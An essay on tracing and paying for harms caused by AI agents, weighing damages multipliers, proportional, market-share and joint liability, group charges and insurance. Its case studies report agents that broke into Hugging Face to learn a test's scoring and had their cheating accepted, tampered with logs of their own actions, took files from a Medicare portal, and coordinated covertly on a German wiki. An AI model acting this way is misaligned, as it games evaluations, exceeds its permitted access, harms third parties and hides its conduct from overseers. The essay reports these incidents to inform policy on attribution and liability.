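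Tracing the attack to OpenAI's agents required information from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own agents were behind the attack.

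OpenAI had earlier clues, which shows that a developer can have the evidence for attribution without recognising it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June. The staff on duty investigated the alert and decided the evaluation could continue.

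Hugging Face might have found the culprit without OpenAI's help. It had brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. The agents had also used accounts on other companies' services, and those companies may have kept records. But the search would probably have taken longer than four days. The police can get a court order for another company's records, whereas a private protection firm without state backing would need that company's agreement.

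### The Medicare files

The second case is more worrying because the victim noticed nothing. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

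OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
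|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Peaked 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim finds out | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim or the public | 21 July | 10 September |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The government will also investigate why its own systems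 missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Services Australia also depended on OpenAI, the company that had caused the loss, to learn what the agent had taken. The agency was checking its own logs, but for some time OpenAI's account was the best it had. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and officials gave their minister the same assurance eight days later. But OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime.

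### What outsiders found without the developer

The German wiki incident is the best evidence that outsiders can trace AI agents without the developer's help. Independent researchers came across the agents' posts in late August and found more than 15,000 edits. Techzine reports that some of the agents had signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had treated the incident as another example of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) and that its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

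The researchers did impressive work, but they were also lucky that the agents wrote on a public site, in plain language, and under names that pointed to one company. Those names alone would not prove much in court, because anyone can claim to be an OpenAI researcher, but OpenAI confirmed the connection.

Public logs can be just as ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers linked some of the activity to a statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where anyone could read the agents' queries and one user's access key. Almost anyone could obtain such keys, and some holders did not guard them well, so tracing the key might lead an investigator to a careless person who had nothing to do with the agents.

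These cases suggest that a private firm can sell detection and technical analysis to potential victims, who will pay for it because it protects them in particular. The firm could also pool its clients' logs, which may reveal a pattern across 50 websites that each have only a handful of odd posts. But tracing the harm to a model and the people running it depends on records held by the developer, who is not the firm's client and may become its opponent in arbitration.

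### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers have already faced a dispute over a cyberattack that was hard to attribute clearly enough to settle who should pay. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers believed that Russia was behind the malware and refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action.

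The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, but this did not settle Merck's claim. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Both courts based their rulings on the wording of the policy rather than on who had launched the attack. They read the exclusion as applying to military action, not to malware that reached a drug company through commercial software. The remaining insurers settled in early 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

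Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, changed its rules while the case was ongoing. From the end of March 2023, it required new cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or protect itself. It also required each policy to set out how the insurer and customer would decide whether a state was responsible.

David Friedman would recommend agreeing on a procedure for attributing harm before any harm occurs, as cyber insurers have done, and protection firms could do the same for AI. But sophisticated insurers with billions of dollars at stake have chosen to rely mainly on governments for attribution. Under model clauses that an association of Lloyd's insurers published in 2021, the most important evidence that a state was behind a cyberattack was the view of the government of the country where the damaged computers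 were. If that government did not name a state, the insurer had to prove the link some other way.

The exclusion also applies only to the largest attacks, so attribution matters most when losses are greatest. If an AI system shuts down a country's hospitals and power stations, the victims' cyber insurance may pay in full if the system escaped from a developer's test, but nothing if a state sent it. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have said which kind of attack it had suffered.

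### Logs and identifiers

A useful log records which version of a model was running, who started it, what instructions it had, what it did outside the developer's systems and when. The developer also has to keep the log long enough. OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, so a policy of deleting such records after a month might have destroyed the evidence.

Searching logs on this scale is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. At that rate, a year of review would cost over $180 million. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that, but it could bankrupt a small one.

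Logs also have to be trustworthy. According to Forlini, the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with the records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the test's scoring system. The developer might also want to change a log that could cost it billions. To make such changes detectable, the developer can send an outsider a short digital fingerprint of each day's log as soon as the day ends. The outsider learns nothing about the contents, but if anyone alters the log later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. This method can't detect a log that was already false or incomplete when the fingerprint was made.

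An identifier for an AI agent would work like a number plate. When the agent visited a website, it would present a number and a digital signature showing that the developer had issued the number. The website would not need to know who was using the agent. If something went wrong, an arbitrator could ask the developer or an independent registry to look up the number and name the account behind it. With such identifiers, Services Australia could have searched its logs for OpenAI's numbers as soon as it heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

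An agent can be traced by its identifier only if it carries one. Developers would probably label their commercial products first, but the agents in both of these incidents were part of internal training or testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have open internet access, so their developer might have seen no need to label them. Criminals would leave the identifier off or copy someone else's, although the signature would make copying harder. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing accidents by developers who are trying to behave well. They also help to clear these developers when someone else's unlabelled agent does the damage.

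Websites could encourage the use of agent identifiers by refusing agents that lack one. This is promising for private protection because each website benefits from its own rule, and a developer whose agents cannot use the web will lose customers. But websites must be able to tell an agent without an identifier from a person, and many public services want to remain open to anyone.

### Reports and outside investigators

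Developers could also tell people when something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because models can show new abilities after release, and that reporting helps uncover new risks. Reporting can also help with attribution, because victims can learn from a report that there is something to investigate.

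The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. According to The Next Web, it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A five-day rule would have brought the Medicare email forward by at least 24 days, but it would not have shortened the 55 days before the developer became aware. Starting the deadline at awareness might even discourage developers from looking hard for incidents. The reports also go to officials rather than the public, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the categories.

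Public incident databases can get basic facts wrong, including when an incident happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published two summaries of the wiki incident that both give the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as its official view. An arbitrator who relied on them would look for logs from long before the event.

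Outside investigators can do better if they have access to the developer's records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, which included the agents' reasoning.

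OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. The investigators concluded instead that the agents could already produce answers likely to satisfy the test, and had broken in mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that their cheating would be accepted. This difference might matter to a court deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period the investigators would examine to 7 to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May and June and the days when OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. The investigators also stated that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring about the period they studied.

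METR has since asked for much broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Protection firms could require this kind of access in a contract with a developer and name the investigator before any incident, but getting the developer to sign would be difficult.

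### Whether developers would do this unprompted

Developers have selfish reasons to keep good records, which they need to fix faults, defend their own networks and answer customer complaints. Records can also clear an innocent company. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar incidents involving government systems and found none, a claim it could make only because it had records to search.

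These reasons are weaker when the records would help a stranger sue. Under Weil's punitive damages, the hypothetical developer would expect to pay $1.9 billion a year for near misses if complete logs let victims trace every one. If poor logs let them trace only half, it would expect to pay half as much, so complete logs would add $950 million a year in expected damages, plus the cost of keeping them. An arbitrator could change this by holding missing records against the developer, but only if the developer had already agreed to that rule.

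Companies disclosed some 2026 incidents much faster than others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, when its customers needed to know to replace their access keys. OpenAI named itself as the culprit within a day of finding the evidence and invited outsiders in, though no law clearly required it to. OpenAI was much slower in the Medicare portal and wiki cases, where the victims were not its customers and had not accused it of anything.

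OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, less than two weeks after outsiders exposed the wiki incident. Tom's Hardware points out that the first six reports did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for over a month. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Announcing a weakness before the victim has repaired it could invite more attacks, which sometimes justifies delaying the public announcement but is also a reason to tell the victim privately and at once.

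By then, fifteen American states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the wiki case proved the need for mandatory rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A developer may sincerely prefer mandatory reporting for every company to voluntary reporting, because the company that searches hardest for incidents will find the most and may look the most dangerous. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but nobody can tell from that number alone whether its agents behave worse than its rivals' or whether it has searched more thoroughly.

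### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a company publishes an *open-weight* model, other people can download it and run it themselves, and the company has no log of what they ask it to do. Whoever runs the copy holds the only complete record and can delete that record, remove an identifier, or modify the model until its behaviour no longer resembles the original's.

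Hugging Face's investigation shows why people still want open-weight models. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed on its network. Investigators can run an open-weight model as often as they like, without the developer's permission, to see whether it behaves like the system in an attack.

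Investigators may be able to identify the model involved, but that won't show who was running it. If 100,000 people have downloaded the model, any of them could be responsible, as could anyone they gave a copy to. Records from cloud companies or websites may narrow the search, but an operator who uses his own hardware leaves fewer of them. The company that published the model may be the only party victims can easily name, and it may not have known the attack was happening.

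## Making firms pay when the cause cannot be traced

Suppose the victims of an AI disaster have a one-in-four chance of proving whose system caused it. A developer that expects to escape liability three times out of four will spend too little on precautions, even if it could pay every claim. A court could make the developer pay more when victims do trace the harm to it, or make several developers pay without deciding which of them was responsible.

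### The damages multiplier

Let *H* be the harm and *q* the chance that victims trace it to the developer and win. If the damages equal *H*, the developer expects to pay only *q* × *H*. If the damages are *H*/*q*, it expects to pay *q* × *H*/*q* = *H*, the full harm.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle and traces it to Jeremy Bentham and Cesare Beccaria. In his example, a firm has a 1 percent chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could limit the damage to $5 million by changing its operations, which would lower the expected harm by $10,000. But if the firm has only a 25 percent chance of having to pay, the change saves it just $2,500. Multiplying the damages by four raises the saving to $10,000.

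Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for the American requirement that the defendant's conduct be reprehensible, since a defendant who escapes liability by luck avoids paying just as one who hides the evidence does.

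A multiplier would also remove one reason for developers to keep poor logs. A developer that victims can trace only half the time would owe 2*H* when caught, and one they can always trace would owe *H*, so both would expect to pay the same.

But the court has to estimate *q* as it stood when the developer decided how careful to be. Craswell points out that it cannot base the estimate on defendants who left enough evidence to lose their cases, because their chance of losing was one and the multiplier would disappear. There are few other cases of AI catastrophe to use. The parties would also have strong reason to dispute the estimate. If the harm is $10 billion, a developer that persuades the court that *q* was 25 percent instead of 20 percent cuts its bill from $50 billion to $40 billion.

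### How far a developer's wealth limits the multiplier

A court can collect *H*/*q* only if the developer's wealth, *W*, is at least that much, so the largest harm that the multiplier fully deters is *q* × *W*. For the invented developer, this is 0.25 × $100 billion = $25 billion. The invented catastrophe does 80 times as much harm, and the multiplied damages would be $8 trillion.

For larger harms, the court takes everything the developer has whenever victims trace the harm. The developer's expected payment is then *q* × *W* times the chance of a catastrophe. The $500 million precaution would save developers of different sizes these amounts each year:

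| Developer's wealth | Victims always trace the harm | Half the time | A quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| $1.4 trillion | $700 million | $350 million | $175 million |
| $4 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

A developer worth $1.4 trillion would buy the precaution if victims could always trace the harm, but not if they could trace it only a quarter of the time. In that case, the developer would have to be worth $4 trillion to break even on the precaution. The prospect of losing the company's value may not deter its owners either, because they may well keep the company if nobody connects it with the disaster.

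Craswell notes that very large penalties can reduce deterrence, because companies may respond by keeping less money for a court to take. One remedy is to improve enforcement. For the $1.4 trillion developer, victims would have to trace the harm about 71 percent of the time before the precaution paid for itself.

He also argues that deterrence often doesn't need the full multiplier. If careful companies are less likely to be found liable than careless ones, taking care reduces both the risk of a catastrophe and the chance of having to pay for one. Suppose the precaution halves the $1.4 trillion developer's risk and also cuts its chance of having to pay for a catastrophe from 25 percent to 10 percent. Its expected payment falls from $350 million a year to $70 million. That saves it $280 million a year, compared with $175 million if the chance of paying had stayed at 25 percent, but the saving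 is still too small.

With AI, taking care could easily make a catastrophe easier to trace. Suppose the precaution is mostly close monitoring, and the resulting records raise the chance of tracing a catastrophe from 25 percent to 50 percent. The developer has halved the risk of a catastrophe but doubled its chance of having to pay if one occurs, so the $500 million it spent on safety leaves its expected payment unchanged at $350 million.

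### Paying in proportion to probability

Courts could make every firm that might have caused the harm pay, instead of relying on the rare cases in which a firm is found liable. Suppose an AI agent wrecks a country's hospital records and does $10 billion of damage. Three developers, A, B and C, each have $100 billion in assets. The evidence gives a 45 percent chance that the agent was A's, 35 percent that it was B's and 20 percent that it was C's. A court that requires a probability above 50 percent to hold a developer liable will award the victims nothing.

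Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, studied how uncertainty about who caused a harm affects people's incentives. In one of his examples, a case of lung cancer might have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. He warns that holding a party liable only when the probability that it caused the harm exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent, may leave some parties with too little liability. Under the alternative, *proportional liability*, each party pays the harm multiplied by the probability that it was the cause. If a $10 billion harm has a 45 percent chance of having been caused by A, 35 percent by B and 20 percent by C, then A pays $4.5 billion, B pays $3.5 billion and C pays $2 billion, and the victims recover everything.

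This gives A exactly the right incentive if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose that each year A has a 4.5-in-1,000 chance of causing such an accident, B has a 3.5-in-1,000 chance and C has a 2-in-1,000 chance. Together they cause an average of one accident a century. A's expected payment is 1/100 × 45% × $10 billion = $45 million a year, equal to the harm it can expect to cause. If A halves its risk, accidents become rarer and its share of the probability falls to about 29 percent. Its expected payment drops to $22.5 million, so A saves as much as it reduces the expected harm.

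The same rule could apply to the AI medical adviser whose 100 extra missed diagnoses are hidden among 50,000 others. Each patient could collect about 0.2 percent of his loss. If the average loss is $500,000, that is roughly $1,000 for each of 50,100 patients, or $50 million in total, which equals the harm the adviser caused. Few people would sue for $1,000, but a protection firm could buy the claims and bring them together.

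The arbitrator has to notice when a developer becomes more careful. Suppose A halves its risk, which is worth $22.5 million a year. If the arbitrator still blames A for 45 percent of accidents, A saves only about $10 million of that, and B and C get part of the benefit. The list of suspects also has to be complete. If there is a 40 percent chance that the agent was a copy of an open-weight model run by someone nobody can find, the victims lose 40 percent of their compensation.

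Proportional liability lets developers cover larger harms with the same assets, because each pays a fraction of the harm every time instead of a multiple of it occasionally. Three equally suspect developers with $100 billion each could pay in full for a harm of $300 billion. That is twelve times the $25 billion limit under the multiplier, though a $2 trillion catastrophe would still bankrupt all three.

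### Market shares and an identical drug

Estimating the probability that each suspect caused the harm is much easier when they all sell the same product. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). From the 1940s until 1971, companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell alleged that her mother had taken it during pregnancy and that it had given her a bladder tumour a generation later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand was in stock, so she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken.

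The court ruled four to three that she could sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

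Suppose that A has 20 percent of the market for AI agents, B has 30 percent and C has 50 percent. For the hospital accident, A would pay $2 billion, B $3 billion and C $5 billion. But A is more than twice as likely as C to have caused the accident. The rule charges C $3 billion more than its probability of having caused the accident would justify, and charges A $2.5 billion less.

Market-share liability suits DES because every maker used the same formula. If the companies' pills were equally dangerous, a company with 20 percent of sales did about 20 percent of the harm, and a company that sold less did less harm and owed less. But an AI developer can make its systems much safer or much more dangerous without changing its sales. Under this rule, a developer with 20 percent of sales would keep only a fifth of the benefit of its own precautions.

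Market share also leaves out systems that nobody has sold. The research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face had no market share, and companies that give away an open-weight model may have no sales to count. Even for DES, the court expected some difficulty in defining the market. It did not say how large a share was "substantial", and the Supreme Court of California later had to decide whether 10 percent of national sales was enough.

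The rule would fit one AI case quite well. Suppose thirty companies sell medical advice from unmodified copies of the same open-weight model. A patient dies after using several of them, and his family cannot tell which company gave him the fatal advice. The copies are as alike as the pills were, so the companies could reasonably pay in proportion to how many patients each had advised.

### Two hunters

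The Supreme Court of California had started from a simpler case, decided in 1948. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell which of them had fired it. The court made both men liable for the whole injury, which lawyers call *joint and several* liability, and left it to "each to absolve himself if he can".

In the hospital accident, the victims could demand the full $10 billion from whichever developer was easiest to collect from. If the three developers then split it equally, each would pay about $3.3 billion. If one had no money, the other two would have to cover its share. This rule goes further than shared residual liability, under which rivals pay only after a known culprit has run out of money.

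The main advantage of this rule is that it encourages developers to keep records. A developer with complete logs can show that its agents were not involved and owe nothing. If B and C can both do this, A must pay all the damages, so it gains nothing by deleting its own logs. Tran describes European reforms and proposals that would likewise shift part of the burden of proof from victims to developers, for example by presuming an AI system defective unless the developer shows otherwise.

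Joint liability also helps victims when the person most to blame cannot pay. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, observe that a terrorist group that used AI to build a weapon is unlikely to have enough assets within a court's reach to compensate its victims. If a court finds that the AI developer shared responsibility, joint liability lets the victims collect full damages from the developer. This gives developers a strong reason to make their models hard to misuse.

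If no developer can clear itself, though, the rule weakens each one's incentive to take care. With an equal split, A pays a third of the damages no matter who caused the accident, so it gets only a third of the benefit of making its own systems safer. The rule also makes a rich, careful developer pay for harm caused by a poor, reckless one.

The victims must also sue everyone who could have caused the harm. The 1948 case involved only two hunters. When victims sued five drug companies out of 200, the court refused to apply the rule because the guilty company might not be among the five. It also considered a 1972 federal case in which blasting caps had injured 13 children. The six defendants made up almost the whole American industry, and the judge was prepared to hold them jointly responsible, partly because they had handed some of their safety work to a trade association. He thought this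 might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers. There are about that many developers of the most advanced AI. But the same reasoning might discourage them from setting joint safety standards, because doing so could make them liable for harm caused by the others.

### Charging the whole group

Pollution from farmland raises the problem in a different form. Fertiliser and soil wash into a river from many farms, and an authority can measure the pollution in the water but not how much came from each farm. Rain and the state of the river affect the result too. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every farm according to the total. If *x* is the pollution measured and *x̄* is the target, farm *i* pays

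*T*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ × (*x* − *x̄*) + *k*ᵢ when *x* is above the target, and

*T*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ × (*x* − *x̄*) when it is not.

The rate *t*ᵢ makes the farm pay more as the river gets dirtier and gives it a credit when the river is cleaner than the target. The fixed penalty *k*ᵢ applies whenever the river misses the target. The authority can use either part alone or combine them.

A farm might free-ride, because its neighbours' efforts also reduce its bill. Segerson avoids this by letting total payments exceed the damage. In the hospital accident, each of the three developers would pay the full $10 billion, for a total of $30 billion. If A prevents the accident, it saves $10 billion, the same amount the victims would have lost. If the developers split the $10 billion equally, A would have only a third of that incentive.

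Here is how the rules compare for A, which would prevent $22.5 million of expected harm a year by halving its risk:

| Rule | A pays after the accident | A saves each year by halving its risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proof above 50 percent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Probability of causation, kept up to date | $4.5 billion | $22.5 million |
| Market share | $2 billion | $4.5 million |
| Joint and several, split equally | $3.3 billion | $7.5 million |
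| Full charge on every developer | $10 billion | $22.5 million |

The full group charge would also restore most of the deterrence that poor tracing removes in a catastrophe. A $1.4 trillion developer would lose everything whoever was to blame, so it would buy the precaution, which would again save it $700 million a year instead of $175 million. The invented developer would still save only $50 million a year, because it would still have too little to lose.

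This is harsh, because a developer with perfect logs and an excellent safety record would be ruined along with the rest. Segerson admits that a scheme based only on penalties cannot reward good polluters, and that the authority needs to know what abatement costs, what damage the pollution does and how each farm affects the total. With AI, someone must also establish that an AI system caused the harm, and every developer would have an interest in denying it. Her scheme seems better suited to frequent harms that can be counted each year, such as break-ins by unidentified AI agents, than to one enormous disaster.

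### What private arbitrators could adopt

A developer's protection firm and the victims' firms could write any of these rules into the contract that names their arbitrator. But the victims have no contract with the developer, and the developer can hire a firm that accepts only lenient arbitrators. Segerson notes that a farmer can escape the charge she proposes only by giving up farming, whereas someone offered a bad contract can refuse to sign it. A private arbitrator has to rely on contracts, so developers can refuse these rules.

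Letting each developer choose its own rule would not fully compensate victims, even if every rule were respectable. A would choose market share, under which it pays $2 billion, over probability, under which it pays $4.5 billion. B would also choose market share, which saves it $500 million. C would choose probability because it would pay $2 billion instead of $5 billion. Together they would pay $7 billion for $10 billion of damage. If any arbitrator applies Rothbard's standard of proof, all three developers will choose him and pay nothing. The victims' firms could pay the developers to accept a stricter rule, but each of the firms' customers would have an incentive to let others cover the cost.

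Business customers are in a better position. A hospital that uses agents from all three developers could refuse to buy unless each developer agrees that, when nobody can tell whose agent did the damage, it will pay in proportion to the probability that its own agent did. Websites could ask for the same promise before letting agents in. These contracts would protect the hospital and the websites, and perhaps some of the people who depend on them, but a stranger whose records were on a computer not covered by such a contract would get nothing.

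Customers would probably not ask for a damages multiplier. Craswell supposes that defects in a product do $5 million of harm and that the seller has to pay a quarter of the time. Buyers then pay a total of $1.25 million more for the product to cover the seller's liability. With a multiplier of four, that amount rises to $5 million, and the few who win their cases get four times as much. He compares this to a lottery ticket, and most people don't want one attached to a product that might injure them. Customers could avoid the gamble by selling the extra part of any future award in advance. Such sales were illegal in America when he wrote, but private arbitrators could allow them, and protection firms would be natural buyers.

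Developers might also accept proportional liability to avoid a full group charge, but only if they believed that someone had the power to impose that charge. Segerson and Wu (2003) modelled a similar threat, in which farmers control their pollution voluntarily because the authority will impose a group charge if they miss its target. They found that this can reduce pollution at the lowest cost without the authority needing information about individual farms.

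### Charging a firm that may be innocent

Libertarians can object to all these rules because most of the companies that pay will not have caused the harm. C pays $2 billion under proportional liability even though there is an 80 percent chance that it did nothing to the hospitals. Rothbard would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Richardson, dissenting in the DES case, sarcastically summarized the majority's reasoning as "Plaintiffs have suffered injury and defendants are wealthy. There should be a remedy." He complained that a company might have to pay even though it very probably played no part in the injury.

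The majority replied that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. This works when there are hundreds or thousands of injured daughters, because a company with 20 percent of the market pays a fifth of the damages to each of them instead of the full damages to a fifth of them, and the total is about the same. But there may be only one AI catastrophe. In that case one developer will have caused all of the harm, and there will be no further cases to offset what the others paid.

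For a catastrophe, a better reply is Soares's argument that imposing the risk was itself a wrong. C exposed the hospitals to a 2-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion, so on Soares's view C owed them $20 million a year whether or not anything happened. Under proportional liability, C pays $2 billion once a century on average, which also comes to $20 million a year. A libertarian who accepts a charge for risk could therefore accept proportional liability as a way of collecting that charge after the harm occurs.

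The same argument counts against the other rules. Market-share liability would cost C an average of $50 million a year for $20 million of risk, and the full group charge would cost it $100 million. If a developer is liable because of the risk it takes, C can legitimately complain about paying for the risks that A and B took.

A pure charge for risk would also change who pays. A developer that can prove from its logs that another company's agent wrecked the hospitals would owe nothing under proportional liability. It would still owe the charge for risk, because it exposed the hospitals to danger, just as the hunter who missed still fired towards a man. People could also sue over the risk before anyone was hurt. Miceli and Segerson (2005) ask in the title of their article whether such claims produce a "race to file". With AI they could well do so, because a developer that can't pay everyone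 will pay those who sue first.

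## Insurers as monitors of AI developers

Damages multipliers and group charges make a developer pay after a disaster, so they deter only a developer that considers that cost beforehand. Insurance charges the developer in advance, through premiums. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money when the developer is careless, so it has a reason to set premiums according to the risk, send inspectors and turn away developers that are too risky. Legal scholars call this *regulation by insurance*. It suits private protection because one insurer can monitor the developer without anyone having to organise 200 million potential victims.

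### An insurer's tools

Insurance first creates moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, and a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer buys the safeguard because it saves $50 million a year in expected damages. With full insurance at a flat premium of $100 million a year, the developer has no reason to keep paying for the safeguard. Trout lists the ways insurers reduce this moral hazard.

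The most direct way for an insurer to restore a developer's incentive to buy a safeguard is to price by risk. If the insurer charges $50 million to a developer with the safeguard and $100 million to one without, the developer buys it. The insurer has to know whether the safeguard is in place, so it inspects the developer. Monitoring alone can change behaviour. In one study that Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and then became 30 percent safer still.

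A deductible leaves the first part of any loss with the customer. With a $2 billion deductible, the safeguard would save the developer only $10 million a year, a third of what it costs. The deductible would have to exceed $6 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. An insurer can more simply make the safeguard a condition of cover, and refuse to pay a claim if the developer had switched it off.

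An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows how powerful this can be. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Most tankers stopped taking the oil because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships. The cutoff depended on that port requirement and on governments telling insurers to withhold coverage. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model without showing anyone a policy, although its business customers may ask for one.

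Insurers sometimes pay for safety that nobody else would fund. A homeowner who makes his house fire-resistant also protects his neighbours, who pay him nothing. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from the added safety of every house it insures. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia with encouraging brick construction and improving firefighters' equipment. Fire insurers also founded the body that drafts many American fire codes, though CSIS notes that those codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them.

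### Who could bear $2 trillion?

An insurer that covered all losses from the hypothetical catastrophe would expect to pay $2 billion a year in claims, or $1 billion with the precaution. It would spend $500 million to save $1 billion, so it would demand the precaution or even pay for it. The free-rider problem would disappear because one company would bear the losses of all 200 million people.

No company could keep such a promise. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold hundreds of billions of dollars in capital worldwide, and that money already backs policies for hurricanes, earthquakes and many other risks. A premium of $2 billion a year would take 1,000 years to add up to one payout. The $20 billion that Trout gives as the limit of commercial insurance for one company would cover 1 percent of the harm.

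The insurer's interest in the precaution shrinks along with its cover:

| Cover the insurer must pay out in the catastrophe | Expected claims per year without the precaution | Saved by the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

With cover limited to $20 billion, the insurer would demand cheap precautions but not this one. It would spend $2 million a year on inspections that cut the risk by a fifth, because they would save it $4 million a year. They would also save the public $400 million a year. This is the best case for limited cover, and it depends on the developer having neglected cheap measures.

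An insurer could also sell cover that it cannot honour. Suppose a company with $50 billion in capital insures the full $2 trillion. It can lose only $50 billion, so the policy costs it an expected $50 million a year, and any premium above that is profit on average. The insurer is then as judgment-proof as the developer was. A rival with equally little capital could charge far less than $2 billion, the expected annual cost of full cover, and buyers would not discover the shortfall until the disaster came.

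Regulators try to prevent this. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, which allows for one failure in 200 years. The hypothetical catastrophe is five times rarer, so that risk alone would not require an insurer to hold more capital. In a society without a state, customers would have to rely on private agencies that rate insurers' finances, and those agencies would have to care about a disaster that very likely won't happen during anyone's career.

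### When insurance reduces harm

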